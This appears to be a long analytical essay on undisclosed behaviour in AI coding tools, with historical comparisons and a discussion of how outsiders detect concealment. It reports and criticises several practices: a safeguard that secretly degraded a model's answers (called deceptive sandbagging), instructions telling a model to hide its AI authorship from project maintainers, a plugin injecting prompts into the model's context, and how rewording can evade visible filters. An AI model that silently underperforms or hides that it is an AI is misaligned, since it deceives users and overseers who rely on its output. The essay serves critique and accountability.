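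On 30 June a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 described the function, and thereallo published the detailed analysis the same day. The security researcher Adnane Khan then confirmed it in three recent versions, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026). Shihipar replied almost at once that the team had since introduced stronger protections, had "been meaning to take this down for a while", and had already approved a change removing the function from the next day's release.

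Anthropic responded much faster than Sony BMG, which took about two weeks after Russinovich's post to announce a recall. But its job was easier, because Claude Code updates over the internet and the mark was not essential to anything. An experiment that Anthropic's own team considered obsolete had also stayed in the product until people outside the company noticed it.

Anthropic's release notes did not record the removal. Agentpedia took version 2.1.197 to be the one without the code, which is consistent with China's later warning that listed 2.1.196 as the last affected version. But Anthropic's *v2.1.197*, dated 30 June, announces only a new model. The Next Web reported that Anthropic approved the removal on 1 July, which would be too late for that version unless one of the dates is off by a few hours. Anthropic's (2026) summary of that week's releases does not mention the removal either,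 though it includes minor features such as a command that plays lo-fi music.

The release notes for 2.1.91 had also left out the function's addition, so a customer who read every release note would not have learned that it had existed. According to Malwarebytes, Anthropic had not published a detailed account of the function by 7 July. The public explanation was mainly an engineer's posts on X.

Users disagreed about how much this mattered. Agentpedia reported that the most popular Reddit thread on the subject had about 1,500 upvotes, but only 73 per cent of its votes were positive, which is low for such a widely read thread. The top commenter pointed out that ordinary software collects far more. Others thought the amount didn't matter. Belanger noted that Anthropic had recently quarrelled with the US government over the company's refusal to let Claude be used to surveil Americans, which made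 a hidden tracker more surprising from Anthropic than it might have been from another company.

### The warnings from China

In early July, Alibaba told its employees that it would ban Claude Code starting 10 July. It cited "back-door risks" in an internal notice and put the program on a list of high-risk software. The company recommended its own coding agent, Qoder, as a replacement.

Alibaba had other reasons for the ban. Anthropic had accused it three weeks earlier of a huge copying campaign, and Alibaba had a competing product to promote. Belanger reports that a source told Reuters the company could also face legal trouble if its staff broke Anthropic's terms. Anthropic's rules already excluded Alibaba, so the ban largely stopped employees from using a tool they were not supposed to have. This makes it poor evidence of how an ordinary customer reacts to concealment. Lizzi Lee of the Asia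 Society Policy Institute told The Next Web that if an American tool can detect that someone is using it in China, a big Chinese company will naturally not want it in the office.

On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, a cybersecurity platform affiliated with the industry ministry, issued a public warning about Claude Code. It said the program contained "security backdoor risks, posing a severe threat", and could send users' location and identity information to Anthropic without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). It told users of versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 to uninstall the program or upgrade to a clean version. The advice to upgrade is odd because Anthropic does not allow these people to use the program, but it suggests that the officials objected to this particular function and accepted the rest of the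 product.

Anthropic answered that users in China had never had permission to use Claude Code, according to Chow's *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (2026). AFP's *China warns of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reported that the company told a news agency the mechanism had checked the device's time zone and whether the request passed through a domain linked to an unsupported region or "a known problematic entity". That description matches the code. The point about permission is also correct, but it does not answer the complaint. A company may refuse to serve people, but it still owes them an honest account of what its software reads on their computers. The check also ran for customers in permitted countries who used a gateway.

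Anthropic has since become more open about excluding users. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that a policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 bases eligibility for Claude on where users live and who owns their company, and provides for identity checks. Some users said they lost their accounts after verifying a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. The new checks are far more intrusive than three bits of punctuation because they can require an identity document, but users know about them.

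### Was it spyware or a backdoor?

A backdoor is a concealed way around a system's access controls, such as a secret password or a hidden program that accepts commands from outside. Penligent checked the marker for such features and found no evidence that it bypassed a log-in, ran commands, collected files or stole passwords. Nobody had shown how an outside attacker could use it. The database correctly warned that the client sent information without consent, but "backdoor" was the wrong word for it. "Identity" was also an overstatement, because the mark itself could show only that a server's address was on a list.

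"Spyware" is a looser term. The marker counts as spyware if the term covers any software that secretly gathers information about its user and reports it to somebody else, because it read the time zone and the server address, sorted the user by them and concealed the result. But most people would expect spyware to read messages or record keystrokes. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) more cautiously called the code "spyware-like". Schmalbach would not call it "proven spyware" and preferred the clumsy but accurate "covert route fingerprinting".

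The exaggeration did harm, as Eckhart's had in the Carrier IQ case. *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* (McCann, 2026) reported that Anthropic insisted its experiment was not a backdoor, and Anthropic was right. The better-founded complaint, that it had hidden the function, therefore got less attention than it deserved.

Claude Code could already read files and run commands, and Anthropic could already change it through updates, so the marker gave the company no new power over anyone's computer. One Reddit user argued that a time-zone check could later become sabotage or data theft, but that risk existed without the marker. The marker did give users new evidence about how Anthropic was willing to use the power it had. Thereallo thought the hidden signal made Anthropic's other privacy statements harder to believe. That seems a fair reaction to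 a disguised function, even a trivial one, because users who can't check every statement have to judge some of them by the company's conduct elsewhere.

### What Grok Build uploaded

SpaceXAI's Grok Build sent far more than three bits. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, cereblab (2026) recorded the traffic of version 0.2.93 on a Mac, using an ordinary consumer account. Grok Build encrypts its traffic, so cereblab routed it through a proxy and installed the proxy's root certificate on the Mac so that the proxy could read it. Superfish had used the same method on Lenovo's customers, but here the computer's owner installed the certificate deliberately and used a test project.

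The project contained canary files, which are planted files that each contain a unique marker. If a marker appeared in the recording, that file's contents must have left the computer. One canary imitated a common type of settings file and contained a fake password and access key.

The recording showed that Grok Build sent data by two routes. The first carried the conversation with the model, and when Grok Build read the settings file, it sent the false password and key this way without blanking them out. This was careless but not surprising since, as cereblab acknowledged, any cloud agent has to send the text the model will process. The client also packed the same text into an archive and sent it to storage by the second route, although the model did not need a stored copy to answer the question.

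The storage route also carried files that the agent had never opened. To find out how much it would carry, cereblab created a project containing about 12 gigabytes of random data. During that session, the conversation with the model came to 192 KB over five requests, while the client sent 5.10 GiB to storage, roughly 27,800 times as much. Most of it went in pieces of about 75 megabytes, and the client was still sending when cereblab stopped the recording. Random data barely compresses, so the model could not have received those files in 192 KB.

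These volumes show that a lot of data left the computer, but not exactly what it was. To find out, cereblab used a real project and told Grok Build to reply "OK" and not to open any files. The client uploaded a git bundle, a single file containing a whole repository. When unpacked, the captured copy contained 47 files, including a canary that the agent had not read, with its marker intact. It also contained the project's history of earlier changes. History can be more sensitive than the current files, because it may still include a password that a programmer deleted last year. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

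The uploads also didn't depend on whether the agent was doing any work. During the 12-gigabyte test, cereblab's free allowance ran out and the server began refusing requests to the model, but the storage server kept accepting uploads. Of the storage server's 83 successful responses in the recording, 76 came at or after the first refusal for making too many requests. If the agent had needed the repository to answer, the uploads should have stopped once the model requests were refused.

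Switching off "Improve the model" did not stop any of this, and cereblab again recovered the unread file. SpaceXAI told consumers in its privacy policy that it might use their data to improve its models and that they could opt out, but cereblab found no mention of the repository uploads in the installation script or the quick-start guide.

SpaceXAI made little effort to hide the function from anyone who looked. The program contained readable names such as "xai-data-collector", and the storage area was called "grok-code-session-traces". These names suggest that the company wanted records of whole coding sessions, perhaps including the project's state before and after the agent's changes. Such records would be useful for training a coding agent, finding faults or measuring performance, but a recording of outgoing traffic cannot show which use the company intended.

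### What the test left open

Cereblab listed the gaps in its evidence, some of them substantial. The test did not show that SpaceXAI trained a model on anyone's code. It recorded more than five gibibytes going out without a failed storage request, but did not show a 12-gigabyte upload finishing. Cereblab had watched smaller uploads succeed but had not kept those recordings. It searched only the set-up materials for a description of the uploads, not everything SpaceXAI had published, and did not test every type of account.

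The canary password file was part of the git repository, but careful programmers tell git to ignore such files, and Cereblab did not test whether Grok Build uploaded ignored files too. The canary key also didn't look like a real one, so a filter that recognises the format of real keys might have blocked a real key even though it let the canary through. The results don't show that every password on a user's computer was exposed, but any password saved in the repository or its history was clearly at risk.

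Cereblab's final version is more believable because it corrects a mistake that would have wrongly cleared the company. An early draft concluded that the large uploads had failed and that the client had deleted them locally, because the main program appeared to be sending less than a megabyte. But a separate process handled the uploads, and some went directly to Google's storage service, so measuring the main program's traffic missed them. Cereblab withdrew the claim after recording the traffic itself.

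The test also revealed a fault unrelated to privacy. Grok Build stored copies of the project on the user's disk until it could upload them. Each copy of a large project could take up about three gigabytes, and under heavy use the queued copies could fill the disk. As with XCP, a function that users had not asked for could also damage their computers.

### SpaceXAI's remedies

By 14 July SpaceXAI had switched off the uploads on the server side and added a "/privacy" command to Grok Build that let users opt out. Elon Musk had promised the company would delete everything it had already collected.

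Cereblab tested the opt-out command and found that it affected whether SpaceXAI kept the data but did not change what the program sent. Like "Improve the model", it applied only to data that had already left the user's computer.

Musk's promise was harder to check. When cereblab updated the findings on 14 July, no one had confirmed that the deletion was complete. SpaceXAI later released the program's source code, which let outsiders inspect what the client did, but not what remained on the company's servers. Sears and Vizio also had to delete what they collected, but under legal orders, so a regulator could act if they failed to comply. When the head of a company makes a public promise, customers can complain if he breaks it, but they may not be able to find out whether he has.

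Anthropic went to some trouble to disguise the very little it sent, while SpaceXAI took whole projects using code that was fairly easy to understand. Taking whole projects must be worse for most programmers, since a repository can contain an employer's trade secrets and other people's passwords, whereas the Claude Code marker revealed little about anyone. But Anthropic's disguise is stronger evidence of intent, because nobody scrambles a list of domains by accident, whereas incomplete documentation can be an oversight.

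### Trae and the Vercel plugin

ByteDance's code editor Trae had drawn a similar complaint a year earlier. In July 2025 a developer who recorded its traffic counted about 500 requests in roughly seven minutes, carrying up to 26 megabytes, and found that switching telemetry off did not stop them. ByteDance said the switch controlled only the telemetry in the code Trae had inherited from VS Code, the Microsoft editor it was built on. That is believable, but a user who saw that telemetry was off would still have misunderstood what the program was doing. The figures cover all of Trae's recorded traffic and do not show that it uploaded people's source code.

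The data can also go to a company that did not make the agent. Vercel, which hosts websites, offered a plugin that helped Claude Code work with its services. In April 2026 the developer Akshay Chugh reported that the plugin sent Vercel the full text of shell commands by default, even in projects unrelated to Vercel, as part of what the company called anonymous usage data. Commands can contain file names, server addresses and sometimes passwords.

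The plugin did request permission before collecting the user's own prompts, but it did so through Claude. It added instructions to the model's background text that had Claude ask the user in the same window and manner as its own questions. A user could easily have thought that Anthropic was asking. Anthropic's page on what Claude Code sends would not have helped, because these commands were going to Vercel.

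## May a developer change what a product does in secret?

A company can secretly take something away from its customers even if no data leaves the device. In January 2017 Apple released iOS 10.2.1, which slowed some older iPhones with worn batteries. The first release notes mentioned only bug fixes and security. Owners had no reason to connect a slow phone with its battery, and some must have decided to buy a new phone.

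### Apple's slower iPhones

Apple had a good technical reason for the change. As a battery ages, its internal resistance rises, so its voltage drops further when the processor suddenly draws a lot of current. If the voltage drops too far, the phone switches off. As an invented example, a 3.8-volt battery with a resistance of 0.1 ohms supplies 3.5 volts when the phone draws three amps. At 0.3 ohms it supplies 2.9 volts, and a phone that needs three volts will shut down, even if the screen showed plenty of charge. Limiting the phone to two amps keeps the voltage at 3.2. Apple's update limited the current by capping the processor's speed on phones with weak batteries.

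In February 2017 Apple told the news site TechCrunch that unexpected shutdowns had fallen by more than 80 per cent on the iPhone 6s and more than 70 per cent on the iPhone 6, but it did not mention the slower processor.

That December, a Reddit user called TeckFire replaced the battery in his iPhone 6s and found that its score on Geekbench, a speed test, rose from 1,466 to 2,526. John Poole, whose company makes Geekbench, then plotted scores from other owners' phones. On the older software, the iPhone 6s scores clustered around a single value. After the update, more clusters appeared at lower speeds. Gradual wear would not produce such distinct clusters, so Poole suspected the software.

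Apple confirmed the slowdown two days later and apologised on 28 December. It said it would never degrade a product to make people upgrade, and it cut the price of a new battery from $79 to $29 for a year. In March 2018 it released an update that showed the battery's condition and let owners turn the slowdown off.

Apple's secrecy led to fines and settlements. Italy's competition authority fined Apple €10 million in 2018, partly over the updates. France's consumer-protection agency fined the company €25 million in 2020 for failing to tell owners that the updates could slow their phones. The same year, without admitting wrongdoing, Apple agreed to pay American owners between $310 million and $500 million to settle a class action, and to pay $113 million to more than 30 states.

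Nobody has shown that Apple slowed the phones to sell new ones, and the fall in shutdowns supports its explanation. But customers who didn't know that a worn battery was the cause couldn't choose to replace it, which was cheaper than buying a new phone. The blogger John Gruber reported that Apple replaced about 11 million batteries in 2018, up from one or two million in a normal year, and Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, told investors that the cheap replacements were one reason for weak iPhone sales. The discount explains part of the increase, but many people evidently preferred a new battery to a new phone once they knew it would help. Apple still slows phones with worn batteries, and few people now complain.

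### What Anthropic disclosed about Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable publicly available model. On page 13 of the 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that it would give some users worse answers without telling them (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) copied the original.

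The policy covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic gave three examples: systems that prepare a new model's first training data and feed it to the model, infrastructure for spreading training across many computers, and machine-learning chip design. It estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

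Press accounts disagree about what happened to these requests. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 quietly rerouted them to a lesser model, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, likewise wrote that the program would default to a less capable one. The original card contradicts both: "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Fable 5 itself would answer, and Anthropic would make it less effective by methods such as these:

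- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user cannot see.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers that a developer adds to the model's internal calculations as it works, to push it towards or away from some behaviour.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and leaves the rest alone. A developer could apply these weights only to selected requests.

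Anthropic did not specify which of these it used. Its revised *System Card* (2026) still describes the first safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which also rules out a simple switch to another model. The reporters may have confused this safeguard with Fable 5's other safeguards, or with the replacement Anthropic had just announced, since both send requests to a weaker model.

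Anthropic also wrote in the revised card that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what it called apparent distress in the model. It reported that the launched version did not increase the signs of distress, but published no measurements of how much worse the answers became.

The effect was not negligible for the organisations concerned, even though the share of total traffic was small. If nearly all the affected requests came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened roughly 30 per cent of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would have weakened about 3 per cent.

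### A policy that was public but invisible in use

The answers to the four questions are mixed. Anthropic told users about the safeguard, and it was franker than most of the companies in the earlier cases because it said outright that the safeguard would not be visible.

Anthropic did not disclose the safeguard on AI development in its launch post, where users were likely to see it. The post described safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, and in it Anthropic promised to inform users whenever one of these sent a request to the older model Claude Opus 4.8. The post also stated that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no such fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions. That was misleading for the researchers affected by the hidden safeguard, because their sessions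 also involved no fallback and so the claim covered them.

Users could refuse the safeguard only by choosing another model. Opus 4.8 remained available, and a cautious researcher who had read page 13 could have used it for everything. But she could not turn the safeguard off or find out when it was on.

The safeguard depended on disguise, so a customer would receive an answer that looked like Fable 5's best effort. A speed test could reveal Apple's slowdown, and a gas analyser could measure a Volkswagen's exhaust. No such simple measurement exists for advice about training a language model, where even a good answer may fail for unrelated reasons.

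The policy also conflicted with Anthropic's own rules for the model. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is not helping, though it need not say why. It calls secretly holding back "deceptively sandbagging". Businesses that build products on Claude face a similar limit, because Claude should by default be willing to tell their users what it can't help with, whatever the business has instructed.

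Anthropic could reply that the constitution governs the model's choices, not what the company does to the model from outside. That distinction is real, but it makes no difference to the person reading the model's answer.

### The critics and the reversal

Within hours, researchers who had read the passage were protesting on social media. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) includes several of their objections, two of which would also apply to an open refusal. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would increase its lead by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, thought that concentrating such abilities in one company would slow science.

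Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, was more concerned with the deception. He called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies. Goldman reported that the critics included safety experts who usually sided with Anthropic.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, made the most detailed case in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict the model, and he found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but consistent. He asked why AI research did not get visible filters too. He wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He worried that a developer could next have a model silently manipulate a workplace whose use of AI the developer considered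 unsafe, though he stressed that Anthropic had not done this.

Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place." The app would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Programs that connect to the model directly would receive a refusal and a reason. When Anthropic announced this, Claude Code was still secretly marking some users' requests.

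In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi gave Anthropic an A+ for reversing course within 48 hours without first defending the mistake, but only a B- for its explanation. He considered the matter mostly settled. Lambert also welcomed the reversal but thought it did not fully restore trust. Willison (2026) would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

Anthropic also noted the change at the front of the revised card, though it removed the original wording. This was a better record than it kept later, when it removed the Claude Code marker without mentioning the removal in its release notes.

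### The best argument for secrecy

People can learn to get around a safeguard when they can see it act. Suppose a rival laboratory wants help with a training system, and the filter catches nine in ten of its requests. If Fable 5 displays a notice whenever it hands over to a weaker model, the laboratory can reword its request until no notice appears, which will take about ten attempts on average. It can then reuse the wording that worked. If the safeguard is silent, the laboratory gets ten plausible answers and must work out which one is genuine.

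Thezvi wrote that a visible safeguard reveals what the filter does and does not catch. The developer then has to widen the filter so that simple rewording no longer escapes it, and the wider filter catches more innocent people. Anthropic gave the same reason for choosing an invisible safeguard. It had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, and an invisible safeguard could be narrow from the start, with very few false alarms. It warned that the visible one would produce more.

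False alarms are a real problem. Fable 5's visible safeguards were so sensitive at launch that they switched Understanding AI's writer to the weaker model for asking "What is protein?" A secret safeguard that affected three requests in 10,000 would have spared many honest users this annoyance.

Anthropic also had reasons for restricting this work at all. It was worried about speeding up AI developers who might not have comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but those terms alone would have restrained only developers who obeyed them. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. Lambert suspected a commercial motive, and thezvi thought the motives were probably mixed but legitimate.

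### Why the argument fails

Honest users cannot tell a restricted answer from a bad one. Suppose that Fable 5 gives a poor answer to one request in ten for ordinary reasons, and that every restricted answer is poor. Across all customers, the safeguard would cause only about one poor answer in 330, so a typical user who suspected sabotage would nearly always be wrong. But if an organisation had 30 per cent of its requests restricted, the safeguard would cause about four in five of its poor answers. A researcher who got a poor answer would not know whether her organisation was being restricted this heavily.

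A secret safeguard therefore makes many more customers suspicious than it affects. Thezvi argued that if a tenth or even half of organisations worry about secret restrictions, the damage is far greater than if a visible safeguard blocks ten times as many requests as the secret one. Anthropic's customers also had a recent reason to worry. According to Goldman, developers had complained earlier in the year that the company had quietly made changes that degraded Claude Code.

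Secret changes can also distort research results. Many academics measure how well AI models do machine-learning work, partly to judge how soon such models might speed up their own development. Suppose Fable 5 can solve 160 of the 200 tasks in a test. If the hidden safeguard recognised 20 of the tasks and cut the number the model solved among them from 16 to 8, a researcher would publish a score of 76 per cent instead of 80. She would have no reason to suspect an error, and anyone who repeated the test would probably get the same wrong score.

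A visible safeguard also lowers scores, but testers can account for it. On Terminal-Bench, which sets agents tasks at a computer's command line, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 88 per cent. It also reported that safeguards had sent Fable 5 to the older model in 20.9 per cent of its attempts, so readers can see that the safeguards partly explain the lower score. If the safeguards had been invisible, outside testers would have seen only the lower score.

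The secrecy might not have worked well against its main targets either. A large laboratory can run the code it receives, measure its training system's speed, and compare answers to the same question sent from several accounts. A graduate student with one account and little computing time has fewer ways to check. So the safeguard would probably have misled some of the least dangerous users for the longest, though even a well-equipped laboratory would have lost time and money.

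Finally, Anthropic was already using visible refusals for risks it considered grave, including biological weapons. It also used them against distillation, where the suspects were Chinese AI companies, much the same groups it hoped to stop here. If visible safeguards were good enough for those risks, it is hard to see why AI development needed a hidden one.

Anthropic's best defence is that it kept the safeguard on AI development secret because it had not had time to prepare it for attempts to get around it. Its other safeguards had been through months of work, and one outside programme of paid testing had lasted more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way around them. But this defence depends on an early release, which Anthropic could have postponed. It could also have accepted a cruder visible filter and more false alarms, as it agreed to do the day after the launch.

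Thezvi raised a harder objection to the critics. Every AI company trains its models to suppress some kinds of answer, usually without telling users and sometimes without fully knowing what it has suppressed. He concluded that everyone accepts some invisible limits and disagrees only about how many. He is partly right, since nobody could list everything a model's training has discouraged. But those limits are part of the product that everyone tests and buys. Anthropic's safeguard made the product worse only for people who sent particular requests, and let them think they had received the usual service.

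Anthropic has kept using visible fallbacks since then. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported that the cybersecurity safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though they still blocked some harmless work. Its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that Fable still passes requests in areas such as virology and toxicology to a weaker model, so it isn't yet usable for professional drug development. Researchers who run into these limits may be annoyed, but they know to look for another tool or apply for special access.

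### A browser bridge and a four-gigabyte model

Companies can also install something extra on a customer's computer without telling her. In April 2026 the privacy consultant Alexander Hanff reported that Claude Desktop, Anthropic's Mac app, had prepared a connection to web browsers by placing a file in the folders of seven of them, including some he had not installed. The file authorised three browser extensions to start a helper program, which runs outside the sandbox that normally keeps a browser away from the rest of the computer. Hanff had not asked for this connection, and the file came back after he deleted it.

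This kind of bridge is an ordinary way to let an AI agent work in a browser, and it does nothing until the user installs one of the extensions. Hanff exaggerated in calling it spyware, because he did not show that it had sent any data. But it did give an attacker who took over an extension another possible route to the computer. It was safer than Zoom's hidden web server, which any website could contact, but like that server, it was set up for a convenience the user had not yet chosen. Anthropic did not respond when The Register, a technology news site, asked about it. A prompt when the user first connected a browser would have avoided the complaint.

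A few weeks later, Hanff found that Google's Chrome browser had downloaded a file of about four gigabytes without asking him. The file contained Gemini Nano, a small AI model that runs on the user's computer. If he deleted it, Chrome downloaded it again. At ten megabits per second, the download takes nearly an hour, and someone who pays by the gigabyte would notice it on the bill.

Google replied that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that the model supported features such as scam detection without sending users' data to Google's servers. It said that Chrome removes the model when a computer is short of resources, and that in February Google had begun introducing a setting to turn off and delete the model.

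The point about privacy is a good one, since a model on the user's machine can check a suspicious page without showing it to Google, but it doesn't address Hanff's complaint. He objected that Google had used his disk and connection without permission, and he argued that both installations broke the European rule on storing information on people's devices. Google could argue that the model is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. That argument seems weak for anyone who never asked for an AI feature, though no regulator appears to have ruled on it.

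### Instructions to hide an AI's authorship

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, roughly half a million lines, in a routine release. Programmers who read it found a feature called "undercover mode", which applied when Anthropic employees used Claude Code on public software projects. The instructions told the model not to blow its cover, and to keep internal code names and unreleased version numbers out of its descriptions of changes. They also told it to leave out the name Claude Code, any mention that it was an AI, and the line that normally credits Claude as a co-author.

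Keeping unreleased products secret is a normal business aim that explains the ban on code names, but not why the model had to hide that it was an AI, since many programmers openly credit Claude with part of their work. Perhaps Anthropic wanted to hide any sign that its employees were testing a new model, or wrote the instruction too broadly.

The Anthropic employee using the tool presumably knew what it was doing, but the volunteers who maintain the public projects and decide whether to accept a change weren't told. Some of them care a great deal about who or what wrote it. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, has banned AI-written contributions since 2024, partly over concerns about copyright and quality. A maintainer can't enforce such a rule if the contributor's tool is instructed to hide signs of AI authorship.

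In Anthropic's defence, a human employee submitted the work and was responsible for it, and programmers do not usually list their tools. Claude's constitution forbids denying the truth to someone who asks, but leaving out a credit is less serious than that. But ordinary customers' copies added the credit unless customers turned it off. The instructions for employees are harder to defend because Anthropic had chosen openness as the default for everyone else.

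In its public statement, Anthropic blamed the leak on human error in packaging the release and said that no customer data or passwords had been exposed. The statement did not explain the instructions.

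## What can outsiders check?

The instructions for undercover mode became public only because Anthropic published them by accident. In most of the earlier cases, outsiders found the practice by taking the product apart or measuring what it did. The last column of this table gives the approximate time from the start of each practice to its discovery.

| Case | Who found it | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|
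| Volkswagen's defeat device | Engineers at West Virginia University | 5 years |
| Vizio's viewing records | ProPublica, partly from Vizio's own filings | 21 months |
| Apple's slower iPhones | A Reddit user and the maker of a speed test | 11 months |
| Sears's tracking program | Ben Edelman, an academic | 9 months |
| Sony BMG's rootkit | F-Secure and Mark Russinovich | 6 months |
| Superfish on Lenovo laptops | Security researchers | 6 months, though one warned Lenovo after about a month |
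| Claude Code's marker | A Reddit user | 3 months |
| Grok Build's uploads | The programmer cereblab | Unknown |

Outsiders also exposed Carrier IQ, Zoom's web server, Avast's data collection and Meta's link between browsers and apps. But Carrier IQ itself disclosed the bug that recorded some text messages, and Anthropic described Fable 5's hidden safeguard in its system card.

### Known scandals are the detectable ones

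Nearly all of these people could physically examine the product, such as a disc, a laptop or a car. The conclusion that outsiders discover concealment is therefore partly circular, because they discover only the kinds they can see.

Suppose a hundred companies are hiding something, half of them in their customers' devices and half on their own servers. If outsiders find 40 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second, the public will hear of 20 cases on devices and 2 on servers, and about nine-tenths of all concealment will seem to happen on devices. The times in the table have a similar bias because the table can't include schemes that are still secret. A secret scheme that began in 2016 would already have lasted longer than any of those listed.

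When the important facts were on a company's servers, outsiders usually learned them only through an insider or a leak. Leaked documents showed who was buying browsing data from Avast, and a former employee of Cambridge Analytica told journalists how the company had used Facebook profiles.

Accounting fraud resembles these server cases because the evidence is in books that customers never see. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied the reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004 and found that detection relied more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees are almost absent from the table above, but they will probably matter more for AI, where much of the product runs on the developer's servers.

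### Estimating what nobody found

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much accounting fraud stays hidden, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal, these companies had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look closely, and journalists and investors were suspicious of them too.

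The method compares former Andersen clients with other companies, counting only frauds that began before the scandal. Suppose 3 per cent of the former Andersen clients had been caught by the end of 2003, but only 1 per cent of the other companies. If both groups cheated equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the Andersen clients, then ordinary scrutiny catches one fraud in three.

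The data covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. Ordinary scrutiny caught between 29 and 52 per cent of fraud, depending on how fraud was defined. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate was 33 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 24 to 45), which they regard as an upper limit because even the extra scrutiny must have missed some fraud. They also checked whether Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies. The two groups looked alike on measures of fraud before the scandal, and the difference was no longer statistically significant from 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded.

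To estimate how common fraud is, Dyck and colleagues took the share of companies caught and divided it by the detection rate. In an average year, 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came out. Dividing that by a detection rate of 33 per cent gives about 10 per cent. This step is less secure than the first. The 33 per cent comes from accounting violations, while the detection rate for securities fraud itself was 47 per cent, which would give about 7 per cent. Dyck and colleagues prefer the lower rate because new auditors were less likely to expose frauds outside the accounts. Most of the frauds counted are also allegations that companies settled before any verdict.

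Nobody has a comparable estimate for software. Making one would require an event that suddenly exposed one group of products to thorough inspection, for a reason unrelated to how they behaved, and left a similar group alone. But in software scandals, people look hardest at the product already under suspicion. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as concealment, which is harder than counting corrected accounts. Even with intense public attention, they couldn't assume they had found everything on a company's servers.

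### Reading the program

The client is the easiest part of an AI agent to inspect, because anyone who installs it has a copy. A programmer can decompile it, turning it back into something close to readable code. This can reveal behaviour that a tester would never trigger by chance, such as a check for a Shanghai time zone. The code shows everything the client could do, but a server-side flag may decide which parts run.

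An inspection also goes out of date quickly. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) counts 494 stable releases of Claude Code between February 2025 and August 2026, nearly one a day. Programmers who read the source code that Anthropic leaked on 31 March 2026 could not have found the marker in Claude Code's date line, because it first appeared in a version released two days later.

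Paixão and colleagues tried to run every stable release of five coding agents, each in a fresh, isolated environment. They gave each release the same 21-character prompt and used their own server to record its first request to the main model. This worked for 1,886 of the 1,911 releases. In the latest version of every agent, the user's prompt made up less than 0.1 per cent of the request. The agent had added the rest, which was mostly instructions, tool descriptions and facts about the computer.

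The study covers the versions of Claude Code that contained the marker but would probably have missed it. The address of a local test server presumably matched neither of Anthropic's lists, so the client would have written an ordinary sentence. Paixão and colleagues also replaced the date with a placeholder before comparing releases. That was sensible because the date changes every day, but it would also have removed the part of the marker that was in the date. A test under one set of conditions can easily miss behavior that appears only under others.

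### Published source code

If a company publishes its source code, outsiders don't have to decompile anything, but they still need to know that the program they installed was built from that code. The best proof is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the published code and get a file byte-for-byte identical to the company's. If the files differ, the reason may be harmless, such as a timestamp or a different compiler, but the published code is then much weaker evidence of what the installed program does.

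Four of the five agents that Paixão and colleagues studied are open source. The researchers could link 1,345 of 1,393 recorded releases to a specific version of the code, using a reference stored in each package. The company writes that reference, so it is useful for research but does not prove that the package matches the code. The researchers also warn that some of what an agent sends comes from other companies' components, and that a flag or default setting can decide whether the agent sends it. Reading Grok Build's published code, for example, would not show how SpaceXAI's server will respond to the client later.

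### A canary test, step by step

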